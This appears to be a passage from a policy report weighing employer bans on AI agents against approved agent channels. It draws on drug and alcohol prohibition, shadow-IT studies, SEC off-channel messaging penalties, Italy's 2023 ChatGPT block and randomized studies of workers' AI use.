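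British Columbia's pilot ended in a similar way. From January 2023, a federal exemption let adults carry up to 2.5 grams of opioids, cocaine, methamphetamine or MDMA. In May 2024, the federal government removed most public places from the exemption at the province's request, and the province let the rest expire in January 2026. Fentanyl was already common in the province before this pilot began. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents* reports that more than 85 percent of people who died from drug poisoning there since 2018 had fentanyl in their bodies. The death rate in the pilot's first year, 46.8 per 100,000, therefore followed years of a highly toxic supply and doesn't show the pilot's effect.

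Both governments removed a penalty without making the drugs safer. The closest workplace equivalent is an amnesty or open permission, not an approved channel, so these cases are weak evidence against offering employees a restricted agent. They are more useful as a warning about timing. If a company permits agents in the same month that a more capable one comes out, incidents may rise regardless of its policy. The company would need a comparison group, such as departments still waiting for access, to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the new agent.

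### When a ban works

Sri Lanka could enforce its pesticide bans because it controlled the supply. *Vendor-based restrictions on pesticide sales to prevent pesticide self-poisoning* explains that the government regulates imports and that only authorized shops may sell pesticides. During US Prohibition, by contrast, many amateurs made their own liquor.

Britain had less control over new synthetic drugs, because most of them came from China. When a government banned one compound, manufacturers switched to a slightly different one. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) compared the dates of British and Chinese laws with the drugs that laboratories found in people who had died. Britain outlawed the open sale of nearly all such drugs in 2016, but laboratories still detected synthetic cannabinoids 112 times in 2021. China banned whole chemical families of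 them that May, and detections fell to 14 in 2022. Rock and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and a few other drugs had become rare before China acted, but the drop in cannabinoids was unusually sharp.

Some researchers suspect that bans on synthetic stimulants sent users back to cocaine, which can be more deadly. Cocaine detections rose from 502 in 2015 to 1,779 in 2022. But detections had already nearly doubled between 2012 and 2015, so the bans can't explain the whole rise.

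Even when a ban covers every local supplier, its effects can still depend on whether neighboring areas allow sales. The rise in infant deaths in dry counties next to wet ones suggests that people were crossing the county line to buy alcohol, or bringing it home.

A ban is most likely to work when there are few suppliers, borders can be enforced and the remaining substitutes are safer. Whether a company meets these conditions depends on what it bans.

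| Condition | Ban on running agent software | Ban on connecting outside agents to company accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | No; anyone can download an open-source agent | Yes; only the company can grant access to its accounts |
| Enforceable borders | On company machines, but not at home | Yes, until data leaves the accounts |
| Safer substitutes | Working by hand is safer; running the agent at home may not be | An agent without company data is safer; one that works on copied files may not be |

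A company has little more control over the supply of agents than Britain had over Chinese chemicals. But it controls access to its own mailboxes and databases as firmly as Sri Lanka controlled pesticide imports, and much of the danger comes from that access. A ban on connecting agents to company systems is therefore more likely to work than a ban on the software. It can still fail if the company lets employees approve connections themselves, as Vercel did.

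### Differences that favour a ban

An employer has more power over its staff than a government has over drinkers, because it owns the laptops, runs the network and can dismiss people. The US Bureau of Prohibition's annual budget tripled to $13.4 million during the 1920s, yet according to Thornton, drinking rose from 1922 onward. A company with a few thousand managed laptops can enforce a ban much more easily, but the threat of dismissal also discourages employees from reporting accidents.

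Employees don't become physically dependent on agents as people do on opioids, so giving one up means slower work rather than withdrawal. People are therefore more likely to obey a ban on agents than a ban on opioids, and less likely to take serious risks to get around it. This advantage shrinks if managers set targets that people can meet only with an agent.

A company's ban on agents also doesn't create a black market. Prohibition closed the legal breweries and distilleries, so drinkers had to buy from criminals, whose alcohol was sometimes poisonous, and the murder rate rose. When one company bans agents, they remain legal elsewhere, so an employee who breaks the rule can download the same program as any other user, with the same security updates. The program may still be dangerous, but the ban doesn't make it more dangerous.

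A weaker form of the Iron Law might apply to AI agents. A powerful agent is hardly more difficult to hide than a simple one, so an employee who will risk their job either way has little reason to choose the simple one. Drinkers under Prohibition faced a similar choice between beer and whiskey. This is conjecture, and none of these studies tests it.

Perhaps the most important difference is who gets hurt. Drug users bear much of the risk of their drug use, so they have a strong reason to accept a clean needle, and many people think they have some right to take the risk. When an agent leaks a customer database, most of the harm falls on the customers and the company. The employee has less reason to choose a safer but slower agent, and no right to accept the risk on the customers' behalf.

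This makes the moral case for tolerating unapproved agents weaker than the case for tolerating drug use. But it favours a ban only if the ban stops employees from running the agents. If employees move their agents to home computers, customers may be worse off, because a company can't warn them about a leak it doesn't know about.

### Differences that favour an approved channel

Employees can easily get around a software ban by using a personal laptop, whereas a drinker in a dry county had to travel to a wet one or find a bootlegger. The company can't search personal laptops, so its strict control over office machines may make the ban seem more effective than it is.

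An employer can also supply an approved agent as a substitute, whereas clients of supervised consumption sites bring their own drugs. Methadone treatment is a closer parallel, because the clinic controls the dose. An employer has even more control, because it can change its agent's limits for everyone at once, so it may be able to reduce average harm by more than most health programmes do.

Many people who use heroin would prefer it to methadone, but an employee may prefer the company's approved agent to an unapproved one if only the approved agent can reach the company's calendar, files and customer records.

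An employer can thus ban outside agents from its accounts and also supply its own agent with enough access to be useful. The ban makes outside agents less useful for work, and the approved agent gives employees a safer alternative. Anyone who still prefers an outside agent has to copy company data out by hand, which takes effort and may leave a trace in the company's logs.

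## Workplace studies of shadow IT, personal devices and private messaging

Having to copy data out by hand will stop some employees, but not all, from using an outside agent. Much depends on how far their employer's rules already slow them down. Researchers have asked office workers about this since the 1990s, first in studies of passwords and memory sticks and later in studies of unapproved software, personal phones and text messages. These cases resemble agent use more closely than drug use or drinking does, because the employer owns the systems and the employee is usually just trying to finish a task. However, most of the studies rely on self-reports, and hardly any count the incidents that a rule prevents.

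### Why employees break security rules

For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 responses to an online questionnaire about passwords, about half from employees of one technology company and the rest from people in organizations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

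Adams and Sasse put much of the blame for insecure passwords on the rules, while security departments tended to blame careless users. Employees who had to change their passwords every month chose ones that were easy to guess or wrote them down. The rule was meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but it probably made passwords easier to steal.

The technology company also required individual passwords so that its logs would show who had done what. Most users had never considered that anyone might track them. The one who had considered it used his colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that they would be blamed if something went wrong. Logs of agent activity can likewise attribute actions to the wrong person if employees share logins.

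Employees at the construction firm, where security threats were easy to see, protected their own passwords very well. People are less likely to see the danger in an agent that copies a mailbox unnoticed.

For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organizations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. They concluded that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves, as well as those they perceive for the organization. An employee will put up with only so much effort for security, and each rule uses up part of that budget. A later set of slides, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that it accumulates from one task to the next.

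If this is right, the same ban on agents will meet more resistance in a company that already burdens its staff with passwords and approvals. An approved agent that constantly asks for confirmation would also use up employees' willingness to comply. But 17 interviews can't show how much employees will put up with, or whether a company suffers more breaches once they reach their limit.

The largest of these interview studies, *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), is based on 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long, with employees of one multinational company in the United States and Britain. The company's head of information security invited staff to take part through a newsletter and promised them anonymity. The interviewers asked about the company's policies without pressing anyone to admit breaking them, and many employees described doing so.

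| What got in the way | What employees did | Number who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls blocked a task | Used a method the policy did not allow, such as renaming a file to get it past a filter | 43 |
| Too many passwords to remember | Wrote passwords down | 37 |
| IT took too long to set up access | Used a colleague's login | 13 |
| Problems with the remote connection | Kept copies of working files on their laptops | 12 |

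One new team member got access to the systems he needed about four months after he joined, when he was about to leave. Until then he had used other people's logins.

All 118 employees understood that they handled sensitive information, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many who broke a rule took a precaution of their own instead, a practice Kirlappos and colleagues call "shadow security". For example, an employee who had no encrypted memory stick used an ordinary one and deleted the files afterwards. Such precautions can give a false sense of safety, because employees may not understand the risk they are trying to reduce.

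Line managers often decided what the rules meant in practice. Fifty-seven participants said they worked out what security messages meant with their manager or colleagues, but the three managers in the study had received no security training. Teams could therefore apply a company's single policy on agents in different ways.

Kirlappos and colleagues recommend that companies learn from workarounds instead of trying to eliminate them. They concede that strict technical controls may prevent workarounds, but expect the controls to cause resentment. Their evidence is therefore stronger against badly designed rules than against enforcement. They did not count security breaches or test whether better rules would have reduced them. The participants were volunteers, so the numbers in the table don't show how common each workaround was across the company.

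In a series of case studies, Pham, Pham and colleagues found that making compliance easier did not necessarily lead people to do more for security (*Information Security and People*). An employer that offers a convenient agent still has to make sure people use it as intended.

### The gains and risks of shadow IT

*Shadow IT* (Silic and Back, 2014) analysed a database of the software on one organization's computers, so its method did not depend on employees' honesty. According to a summary of the paper, *Shadow IT A view from behind the curtain* (2015), the data came from a scan of every PC and laptop at a Fortune 500 firm with more than 10,000 employees.

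The most used types of unapproved software included utility tools and "greynets", network applications that use evasive techniques to get through a company's network. A network block might therefore not stop some of the most popular programs. This kind of scan finds installed software, whether or not people still use it, but misses personal devices and web services that need no installation.

Silic and Back also concluded that employees knew about the risks but carried on, and that company policies were often unclear or missing. They regarded restriction as a valid countermeasure but not a solution.

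*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviews 107 academic works published between 2000 and 2018. It covers shadow IT and "business-managed IT", which a department runs with the IT department's knowledge.

| Gains | Share of works that mention them | Risks | Share of works that mention them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | 33% | Weak security or privacy | 33% |
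| More innovation | 25% | Poor integration, inconsistent data | 28% |
| More flexibility | 16% | Duplication and inefficiency | 26% |
| More satisfied users or customers | 11% | Loss of control | 22% |
| Better collaboration | 9% | Dependence on a few people, risk of outages | 15% |

These percentages show how often researchers discuss each outcome, not how large it is, so the equal figures for productivity and security don't mean that the two cancel out. The review also combines hidden and open systems, so it can't show how much of the gain a company would lose by bringing its shadow systems into the open.

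Some of the gains were substantial. Employees at one company built a web platform that let sales representatives and engineers produce construction drawings, schedule orders and calculate costs. But few of these projects brought the expected economic benefits, such as lower transport costs. Often one or two employees built a system without documenting it, and the company then depended on them to keep it running. Agents make such tools easier to build, so this problem may become more common.

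The people who benefit tend to notice fewer of the risks. In one study that Klotz and colleagues describe, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats, compared with four of ten business managers. A survey of department heads might therefore make a permissive policy look better than a survey of IT staff would.

Klotz and colleagues conclude that a complete ban on shadow IT does not seem reasonable, because it would lose the benefits of shadow IT and could discourage staff from innovating. They add that a strict ban may make more sense for critical processes and highly regulated businesses. Both recommendations are based mostly on qualitative research. Of the 107 works they reviewed, 63 were qualitative, 16 were quantitative, six combined the two approaches and 22 contained no empirical data.

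One finding in the review complicates the case for approved channels. Haag and colleagues compared people who used shadow systems with people who didn't, and both groups found the official system equally useful. They inferred that improving the official system would probably not stop people from using shadow systems. Employees who are content with the company's agent might likewise keep running their own.

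### Shadow IT at a firm that forbids it

van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, studied the Dutch branch of a large professional services firm with more than 5,000 employees. The firm forbids external tools for business tasks and provides approved software through an internal app store. Its controls are fairly loose. An employee can install other software after typing in a reason, and the firm compares what people use with a blocklist and emails those who break the rules. Staff can also ask IT to approve a new tool.

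Researchers invited 2,000 employees to take a survey and analysed 450 responses. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had used self-installed applications for client projects, and 46 percent had used them for general work. For unapproved cloud services, the figures were 28 and 19 percent. All types of shadow IT appeared across departments and ranks.

Interviews with 32 employees help explain why people use unapproved tools. Ten said the approved tools lacked a function they needed, and eight said they were used to another program. Only 15 were familiar with the policy. Most participants associated shadow IT with data leaks, including some who used it anyway. Few used the official process to get a tool approved. One said he didn't know who IT was, and saw a request as a negotiation he would have to win. An approved channel can therefore fail because employees can't find it or expect a refusal.

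The interviews also contain some direct evidence of displacement. One manager said that when the company blocks a website or an email, people pick up their phones or switch to another browser, and added, "If they really need it, people will find a way". Seven of the 21 interviewees who worked with clients said they used laptops supplied by the client, and some employees thought the client was responsible for the software on those machines. A ban can thus move a risk to another company as well as to an employee's home.

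Another participant said he now understood why the interview was anonymous, because he thought people could really get punished for such things. Participants would probably have disclosed less to an employer asking the same questions under its own name.

This study shows that a lot of shadow IT can continue under a ban, but not how much there would have been without one. Van Acken and colleagues had no comparison group and did not survey the firm before the policy took effect. The people who answered may also differ from the majority who didn't.

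### What happened to 27 shadow systems

Once a company discovers a shadow system, it has to decide what to do with it. In *Leaving the Shadow*, Fürstenau, Rothe and Sandner (2020) traced what happened to 27 such systems at organizations headquartered in Germany or Switzerland. They conducted 35 interviews in 2015 and 2016 with people who had built, used or supervised the systems.

| What the organization did | Number of systems | Example |
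|---|---|---|
| Phased it out without a replacement | 4 | Onboard computers that guided a waste company's trucks |
| Replaced it with another system | 11 | A file service that staff had secretly hosted in one of the firm's data centres |
| Kept it and put IT in charge | 4 | A tool that delivered market data to three units of a savings bank |
| Kept it and left the department in charge | 8 | A program that a reinsurance firm used to simulate natural disasters |

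The organizations shut down 15 of the 27 systems. They replaced 11 of those, usually because the work still needed doing, and removed the other four without a replacement. For most of these systems, then, a ban alone would have left employees without a tool for a task that mattered to the organization.

Systems were most likely to disappear if they had technical faults and also depended on a few people or an unreliable supplier. The truck computers had both problems. Their software platform soon became outdated, the consultant who sold them had set the price too low, and the software company went bankrupt. The organizations discontinued only two of the eight systems that had many users. A company that discovers an agent when several departments already rely on it may therefore find it hard to switch off.

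Organizations with strict IT policies did not always remove shadow IT systems. In three cases, an organization with strict rules kept a system that worked well and transferred it to the IT department. Where the rules were relaxed, the original department tended to stay in charge of the system.

The department and IT trusted each other in only four of the 27 cases, and in all four the organization replaced the system. At one IT service company, an employee had built a planning database that nobody else could maintain and that had caused serious planning failures or near-failures. The company involved him in building the replacement, to which he contributed his knowledge of the work, and did not punish him. An employer could treat the builder of a useful but unsafe agent the same way.

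Fürstenau and colleagues asked about systems that the interviewees considered critical or revealing, so the numbers in the table are not typical rates. The study also covers only systems that came to light. It doesn't show whether the organizations had fewer security incidents afterwards, or whether employees built new systems in secret.

### Personal phones and laptops

The New Zealand Government's *Why people use shadow cloud* describes the use of personal phones for work as shadow IT that has become accepted practice. Employers who allow this often require *enrolment*, in which the employee installs software that lets the company, for instance, require a passcode or erase company data from a lost phone.

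An enrolment programme is a kind of approved channel, and it also has switchers, newcomers and holdouts. The holdouts keep reading work email on phones they refuse to enrol, for instance because they don't want their employer's software on a device that holds their private messages and photographs.

The firm that van Acken and colleagues studied refused access to any phone that lacked its management software. Even so, 24 percent of respondents reported using a private device or a personal email account for work. Some forwarded work email to personal accounts, which takes it out of the company's reach. Others did less risky things, such as phoning clients or combining their work and private calendars. Without an earlier figure for comparison, we can't tell whether the rule reduced the use of private devices.

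Reliable data on the other effects of such programmes are scarce. To judge them, an employer would need to know how many people enrol, what it costs to manage each device, how many people refuse over privacy concerns and how many of those still use their devices for work. Klotz and colleagues cite an argument that the trust behind a bring-your-own-device culture might matter more than stricter rules, but this is a hypothesis about incidents rather than a count of them.

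The privacy objection is probably weaker for agents. A company can run an approved agent on its own cloud machine, so employees don't have to let the company manage their phones. They may still object to logs that record everything they ask the agent to do.

According to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* for 2023, 80 to 90 percent of successful ransomware compromises originated on unmanaged devices. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organization's files until the victim pays. Unmanaged devices are those the organization's security tools don't control, which can include forgotten servers and contractors' computers as well as employees' laptops.

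Unmanaged devices could plausibly cause more attacks to succeed, because they often lack updates and nobody monitors them. But the figure by itself shows only an association. It gives the share of attacks that involved such devices, not the risk each device adds. Suppose 85 percent of compromises start on unmanaged devices. If those make up 20 percent of devices in use, each one is about 23 times as likely as a managed device to be the starting point. If they make up 85 percent, the risk is the same for both. Organizations with many unmanaged devices may also be careless in other ways, such as keeping poor backups or using weak passwords.

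Even if unmanaged devices do cause most of these attacks, Microsoft's figure doesn't show whether to ban personal devices or enrol them, because it doesn't measure how many employees would comply with each policy. Either policy would reduce the number of unmanaged devices if employees complied.

Very few published studies compare an organization's incident rate before and after it changed its policy on personal devices or shadow IT. Klotz and colleagues classified the research methods in all 107 works they reviewed. They list interviews, documents, surveys, observation and five experiments, but have no category for records of security incidents. Most claims that a permissive or a strict policy is safer therefore rest on what people said in interviews and surveys.

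Even a before-and-after comparison could mislead, because enrolment changes which incidents the company can detect. A better test would enrol departments in random order and count only incidents that the company could detect equally well in enrolled and unenrolled departments, such as intrusions into its central servers. An employer could test an approved agent service the same way.

### Private messages at US financial firms

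US law requires brokers and investment advisers to keep copies of most of their business communications so regulators can check them later. Texting a client is not illegal in itself, but a text on an employee's own phone usually leaves no copy with the firm. Lawyers call these messages "off-channel". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, began investigating off-channel messaging in 2021.

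The penalties grew quickly. By February 2024 the SEC had imposed $1.7 billion on banks including JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Later that year, the SEC put its total since December 2021 at more than $2 billion, from over 100 firms, in a statement quoted in Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Sweep Continues*. Holland & Knight (2024) gives a total of more than $3 billion, which apparently includes the CFTC's penalties. In January 2025, 12 more firms agreed to pay the SEC over $63 million.

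Off-channel messaging was widespread and had gone on for years. The firms in the February 2024 cases admitted that employees had used personal text messages to discuss their employers' business, including recommendations and advice. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off-Channel Communications* notes that senior executives also sent such messages. A rule is hard to enforce when the people responsible for enforcing it are breaking it. A company that bans agents could face the same problem if its executives use their own.

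A technical block also failed at the brokerage Schwab. According to its settlement with the SEC, Schwab gave some employees phones with restricted texting, and discovered in January 2021 that its phone provider had mistakenly allowed texts. Any block on agents could fail in a similar way, so it needs regular testing.

These cases are strong evidence that a ban can leave an organization with a poor view of what its employees are doing, even in an industry legally required to keep records. They are much weaker evidence about how a ban affects use or harm. The SEC penalized firms for missing records, whether or not the messages had hurt a client, and nobody knows how many messages employees would have sent without the rules. The firms that paid penalties are also not a random sample, because the SEC chose which ones to investigate.

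Financial firms also had less control over texting than an employer has over agents, because two people can discuss a trade on their own phones without using any company system. The two cases are more alike when an employee copies data into an agent at home, because the employer can see as little of this as a bank can see of a private chat.

In August 2024, the SEC announced settlements with 26 firms over off-channel communications, with penalties between $400,000 and $50 million. Three of the firms had reported themselves and paid between $1.6 million and $5.5 million, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *SEC Enforcement Sweep Regarding Off-Channel Communications Net 26 More Settlements*. The SEC said it had significantly reduced their penalties for this reason. An employer could similarly reduce penalties for staff who declare their agents, although the SEC's settlements don't show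 how many firms came forward only because of the reduction.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) goes further and advises employers not to reprimand staff when they discover shadow IT. Its *Spotlight on shadow IT* warns that colleagues will otherwise be reluctant to admit to their own unapproved practices. This is sensible advice for learning what staff use, but the NCSC offers no data on whether leniency also leads more people to break the rules, which experiments on penalties test more directly.

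Employers can also make private messaging unnecessary. The NCSC recommends providing an approved service when staff are using an unapproved one for messages or video calls. In finance, the equivalent is *archived messaging*, in which employees text clients through a system that automatically saves a copy for the firm and is nearly as convenient as ordinary texting. Greenberg Traurig points out that firms often have trouble integrating this technology with their existing systems, and that some other kinds of message are hard to capture by any means.

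There is no good evidence yet on whether archived messaging has reduced private messaging. A firm's archive records the messages employees send through the approved system, but not those they still send outside it. A fall in penalties would not show a reduction either. White & Case's *SEC Announces Possible Last Wave of Off-Channel Communications Enforcement Actions* suggested that the January 2025 cases might be the last because of the change of administration in Washington, so penalties could fall even if employees kept texting as before. A firm could get better evidence by asking a random sample of its clients how its staff contact them, once before it introduces the archive and again a year later.

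## Experiments and natural experiments on bans, penalties and access

A firm that surveyed its clients before and after introducing an archive couldn't be sure that the archive caused any difference. Randomized trials and natural experiments separate a policy's effect from other influences more reliably, and a few concern bans on AI tools or offers of approved ones.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

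Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, citing privacy concerns. The block ended four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to those concerns. Because the block was sudden and applied only to Italy, economists could use public records of GitHub activity to compare Italian programmers with programmers elsewhere.

Three analyses of the block use a method known as *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change in Italy and subtracts the change in countries without a block:

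effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose Italian developers' output falls from 100 to 90 while French developers' output falls from 100 to 96, perhaps because Easter is approaching. The estimated effect of the block is a fall of 6, not 10. The method assumes that output in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the block. Researchers can't verify this, but they can check whether output in both followed similar trends before the block.

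*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent for two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. That figure covers only releases (versions of a program packaged for other people to install) by developers who listed an employer or other organization on their profiles. On an average day, 2.4 percent of these developers published a release, and the block lowered this by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity did not clearly change, and neither did the output of developers without a listed organization. Of the 16 estimates in the main results, only the one for releases was statistically significant at the 5 percent level, and about one significant result would be expected by chance alone.

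*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first paper a year later. It found that less experienced developers became more productive. It found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output, though they closed slightly fewer reported problems. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for less experienced developers and a fall in output overall.

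| | 2023 paper | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8,193 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period studied during the block | 2 working days, then 3 more | 4 working days | 4 weeks |
| Main measure of output | Whether a developer published a release that day | Whether a developer did any productive work on GitHub that day | Number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes each week |
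| Overall result | About 50% fall, only for developers with an organization | No clear change | 6.4% fall |
| Less experienced developers | No clear change in releases | About 8% more likely to be productive on a given day | 15.2% fall |

The results differ partly because the papers measure different things. A developer can postpone a release for two days without writing less code. A yes-or-no measure of daily work can also miss a drop in output from someone who still works every day, although Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they counted actions instead.

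Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short a period, because software development runs in cycles of design, coding and testing. But when they looked only at the first week of the block, they found an immediate fall of 8.7 percent, so the length of the period can't fully explain the disagreement. In their weekly estimates, output fell clearly in the first week, hardly at all in the third and perhaps again in the fourth.

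The disagreement about beginners is harder to resolve. Both papers measure experience by the age of a GitHub account, but the 2024 paper counts the newer half of accounts as less experienced, while the 2025 paper counts only the newest quarter as novices. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT was giving beginners code with errors they couldn't easily recognize, so losing it helped them. Bonabi and colleagues think novices depended on ChatGPT. In their data, novices' output was still about 8 percent lower in the four weeks after access returned. They interpret this as lasting disruption, but something other than the block could also have been affecting Italian beginners.

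The papers also disagree about which alternatives were available. The 2024 paper states that the chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible, but the 2025 paper dates Claude's European launch to May 2024 and Bard's to July 2023. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, worked throughout. Output fell by 5.2 percent in projects in languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5 percent in projects in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues conclude that few developers switched to Copilot. The difference may be due to chance, but we'd expect a smaller drop in the supported languages if some developers did switch.

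The 2023 paper also looked for evasion. On the first working day of the block, Google's index of Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 percentage points. Over that week, the number of people using Tor bridges, unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9 percent. These figures cover all Italian internet users and don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT or gave up, but they cast doubt on the 2025 paper's assumption that few developers were using VPNs in the first week.

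Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organizations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their own networks. People may therefore have used these tools mainly on private devices at home. Employers worry about this kind of displacement, but neither paper's data could show whether it happened.

The block is weak evidence of what would happen under an employer's lasting ban. The regulator acted against OpenAI, so Italian users had no penalty to fear and no reason to hide their use from a manager. Companies had little time in four weeks to introduce a substitute, and some people may have postponed work until access returned. The researchers also measured output on public projects, not leaks, mistakes or how many people stopped using AI. A chatbot from 2023 could do much less than a current agent, so losing an agent might disrupt a developer's work more.

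### Whether penalties deter rule-breaking

An employer can also punish people who break its rules. According to deterrence theory, which comes from criminology, people are more likely to obey if they expect punishment to be certain, severe and quick.

*A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies with a total of 10,547 observations. Employees who expected punishment to be more likely, more severe or faster tended to report more compliance with security rules. These relationships were small to medium, and weakest for speed. Informal penalties, such as losing colleagues' respect, were about as strongly related to compliance as official ones.

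It is unclear whether the certainty or the severity of punishment matters more. *Do it or else*, a study of one organization with a robust security programme, found that employees' intentions to follow the rules depended on how severe they thought the punishment would be, but not on how certain it was. In the meta-analysis, both mattered. An employer can make penalties more severe by rewriting its policy, but to make them more certain it has to detect violations, which is difficult when an agent runs on a home computer.

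The severity of penalties was more strongly related to behaviour in studies of malicious or partly malicious acts, such as software theft and unauthorized access, than in studies of well-meaning rule-breaking. Most employees who install an agent want to finish their work, so heavier penalties may influence them less than they would influence people acting maliciously.

People can also persuade themselves that a rule doesn't apply to them, which criminologists call *neutralization*. Siponen and Vance (2010) tested neutralization alongside penalties by asking employees to respond to written scenarios. Employees who accepted excuses such as "nobody gets hurt" or "I had no other way to finish the job" were more willing to break security rules, and once the analysis included these excuses, formal penalties no longer had a clear effect. Someone whose agent has never caused a visible problem can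 easily make both excuses. An employer might therefore do better to explain the damage an agent can do and provide another way to finish the job.

Strict rules can also cause resentment, as Kirlappos and colleagues warned in their study of workarounds. In a few of the studies in the meta-analysis, employees who expected more punishment complied less. Resentment or chance could explain this, or employers may have tightened penalties because employees were already breaking the rules. On average, employees who expected more punishment still complied more after Trang and Brendel corrected for sampling and measurement error. This relationship was stronger in countries where people more readily accept unequal power, so the same penalty may work differently across a multinational company's offices.

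Much of this research measures what people say they would do. In a typical study, participants read about an imaginary employee who breaks a rule, then rate how likely they would be to do the same. This makes honest answers easier because nobody has to confess, but people may act differently under a real deadline. Trang and Brendel found no clear difference between studies that used scenarios and those that asked about participants' own behaviour, but the second group also relied mostly on self-reports.

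The meta-analysis also left out effects from experiments that varied penalties, so it shows only correlations. An employee who takes security seriously may both follow the rules and assume that the company punishes people who break them.

The larger gap is that a scale from "would comply" to "would not comply" can't show whether people who break the rule would hide it better. If a threat of dismissal led a few employees to give up their agents and the rest to move theirs to home computers, a study of intentions might show only the increase in compliance.

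### A randomized request not to use AI

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) measured whether online workers used AI and whether they admitted it. They paid 720 workers to summarize medical abstracts and randomly divided them into nine groups. The groups differed in whether the instructions asked workers not to use AI and whether a technical obstacle made it harder, such as showing the text as an image or disabling copying and pasting. A classifier trained on human and AI summaries then estimated how many workers had used AI, and a follow-up survey asked them directly.

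| Condition | Estimated use | Admitted use |
|---|---|---|
| No request, no obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% |
| Direct request only | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Text as an image only | 21.5% | 10.4% |
| Copying and pasting disabled only | 24.1% | 4.9% |
| Direct request and text as an image | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Direct request and copying and pasting disabled | 15.8% | 9.1% |

The direct request, which resembles an unenforced ban, lowered estimated use from about 24 to 19 percent, averaged across the conditions with and without obstacles. Merely asking people to write in their own words made no clear difference. Combining a direct request with an obstacle almost halved use, even though people could easily get around the obstacles by retyping.

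The request alone reduced admitted use far more than estimated use. If the estimates are right, more than half of AI users admitted it when there were no restrictions, but only about one in eight did after a direct request. This is the loss of visibility that critics of bans predict. But each group had only about 80 people, so the 3 percent who admitted using AI after the request were two or three workers, and the pattern did not hold when the researchers also disabled copying and pasting. The results from all nine groups combined are a more reliable sign of concealment. Of the 31 workers with strong evidence of AI use, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's web page, only 11 admitted it.

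Obstacles to AI use can also make the remaining use harder to detect. Copying and pasting is one sign that someone is using AI, so disabling copy and paste removes a way to detect people who still use it. Similarly, a company that blocks agents on its laptops may lose the records that would have shown who was running them.

A drawback of the direct request was that, among summaries the classifier judged to be human, those by workers who had received it kept less of the essential information. Veselovsky and colleagues did not threaten to punish anyone, and their participants were doing a single task for a stranger. Employees have more to lose, both by breaking a rule and by admitting that they did.

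### Randomized offers of an approved tool

The best evidence on how many people accept an approved tool comes from a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Copilot and were free to use it or ignore it.

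About nine in ten used it at least once in six months, but weekly use fell from 55 percent in the first week to about 37 percent in the last two months. An employer that counts everyone who has ever logged in could therefore greatly overestimate how much its approved channel has replaced other tools.

Copilot use varied widely by firm, from an average of 6.3 percent of weeks per worker at the firm with the lowest use to 75 percent at the firm with the highest. A worker's firm explained 26 percent of the variation in use, compared with 12 percent for the worker's earlier habits in email, meetings and documents, and less than 5 percent for industry. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training or management practices explain the differences between firms, but they couldn't measure either. All 66 firms had volunteered to try Copilot early, so differences among ordinary employers may be larger.

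People who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, out of an average of nearly 12. The average saving among everyone who received access was 1.3 hours. The researchers found no similar saving in meetings, where changing a habit requires colleagues to cooperate.

The experiment doesn't show whether Copilot replaced unapproved tools. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper, notes that most of the workers could also use other AI tools, such as ChatGPT, but Microsoft's data covered only its own products. The study therefore counts the people an approved channel attracts, but it can't distinguish workers who gave up ChatGPT for Copilot (the earlier model's switchers) from those who had never used AI (its newcomers) or those who kept using both. It has no information about the model's holdouts and didn't measure security incidents.

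### Experiments on employers' rules

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly assigned employees to either a ban on AI agents or an approved channel. The closest studies vary how people use an approved tool or which tool they receive.

In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of a large US retailer the same AI tool and varied the structure around its use. A protocol requiring employees to use the tool in pairs was associated with lower-quality documents. Rules about an approved tool can therefore make it less useful even without restricting what it can access, which may matter if employees have a more convenient tool at home.

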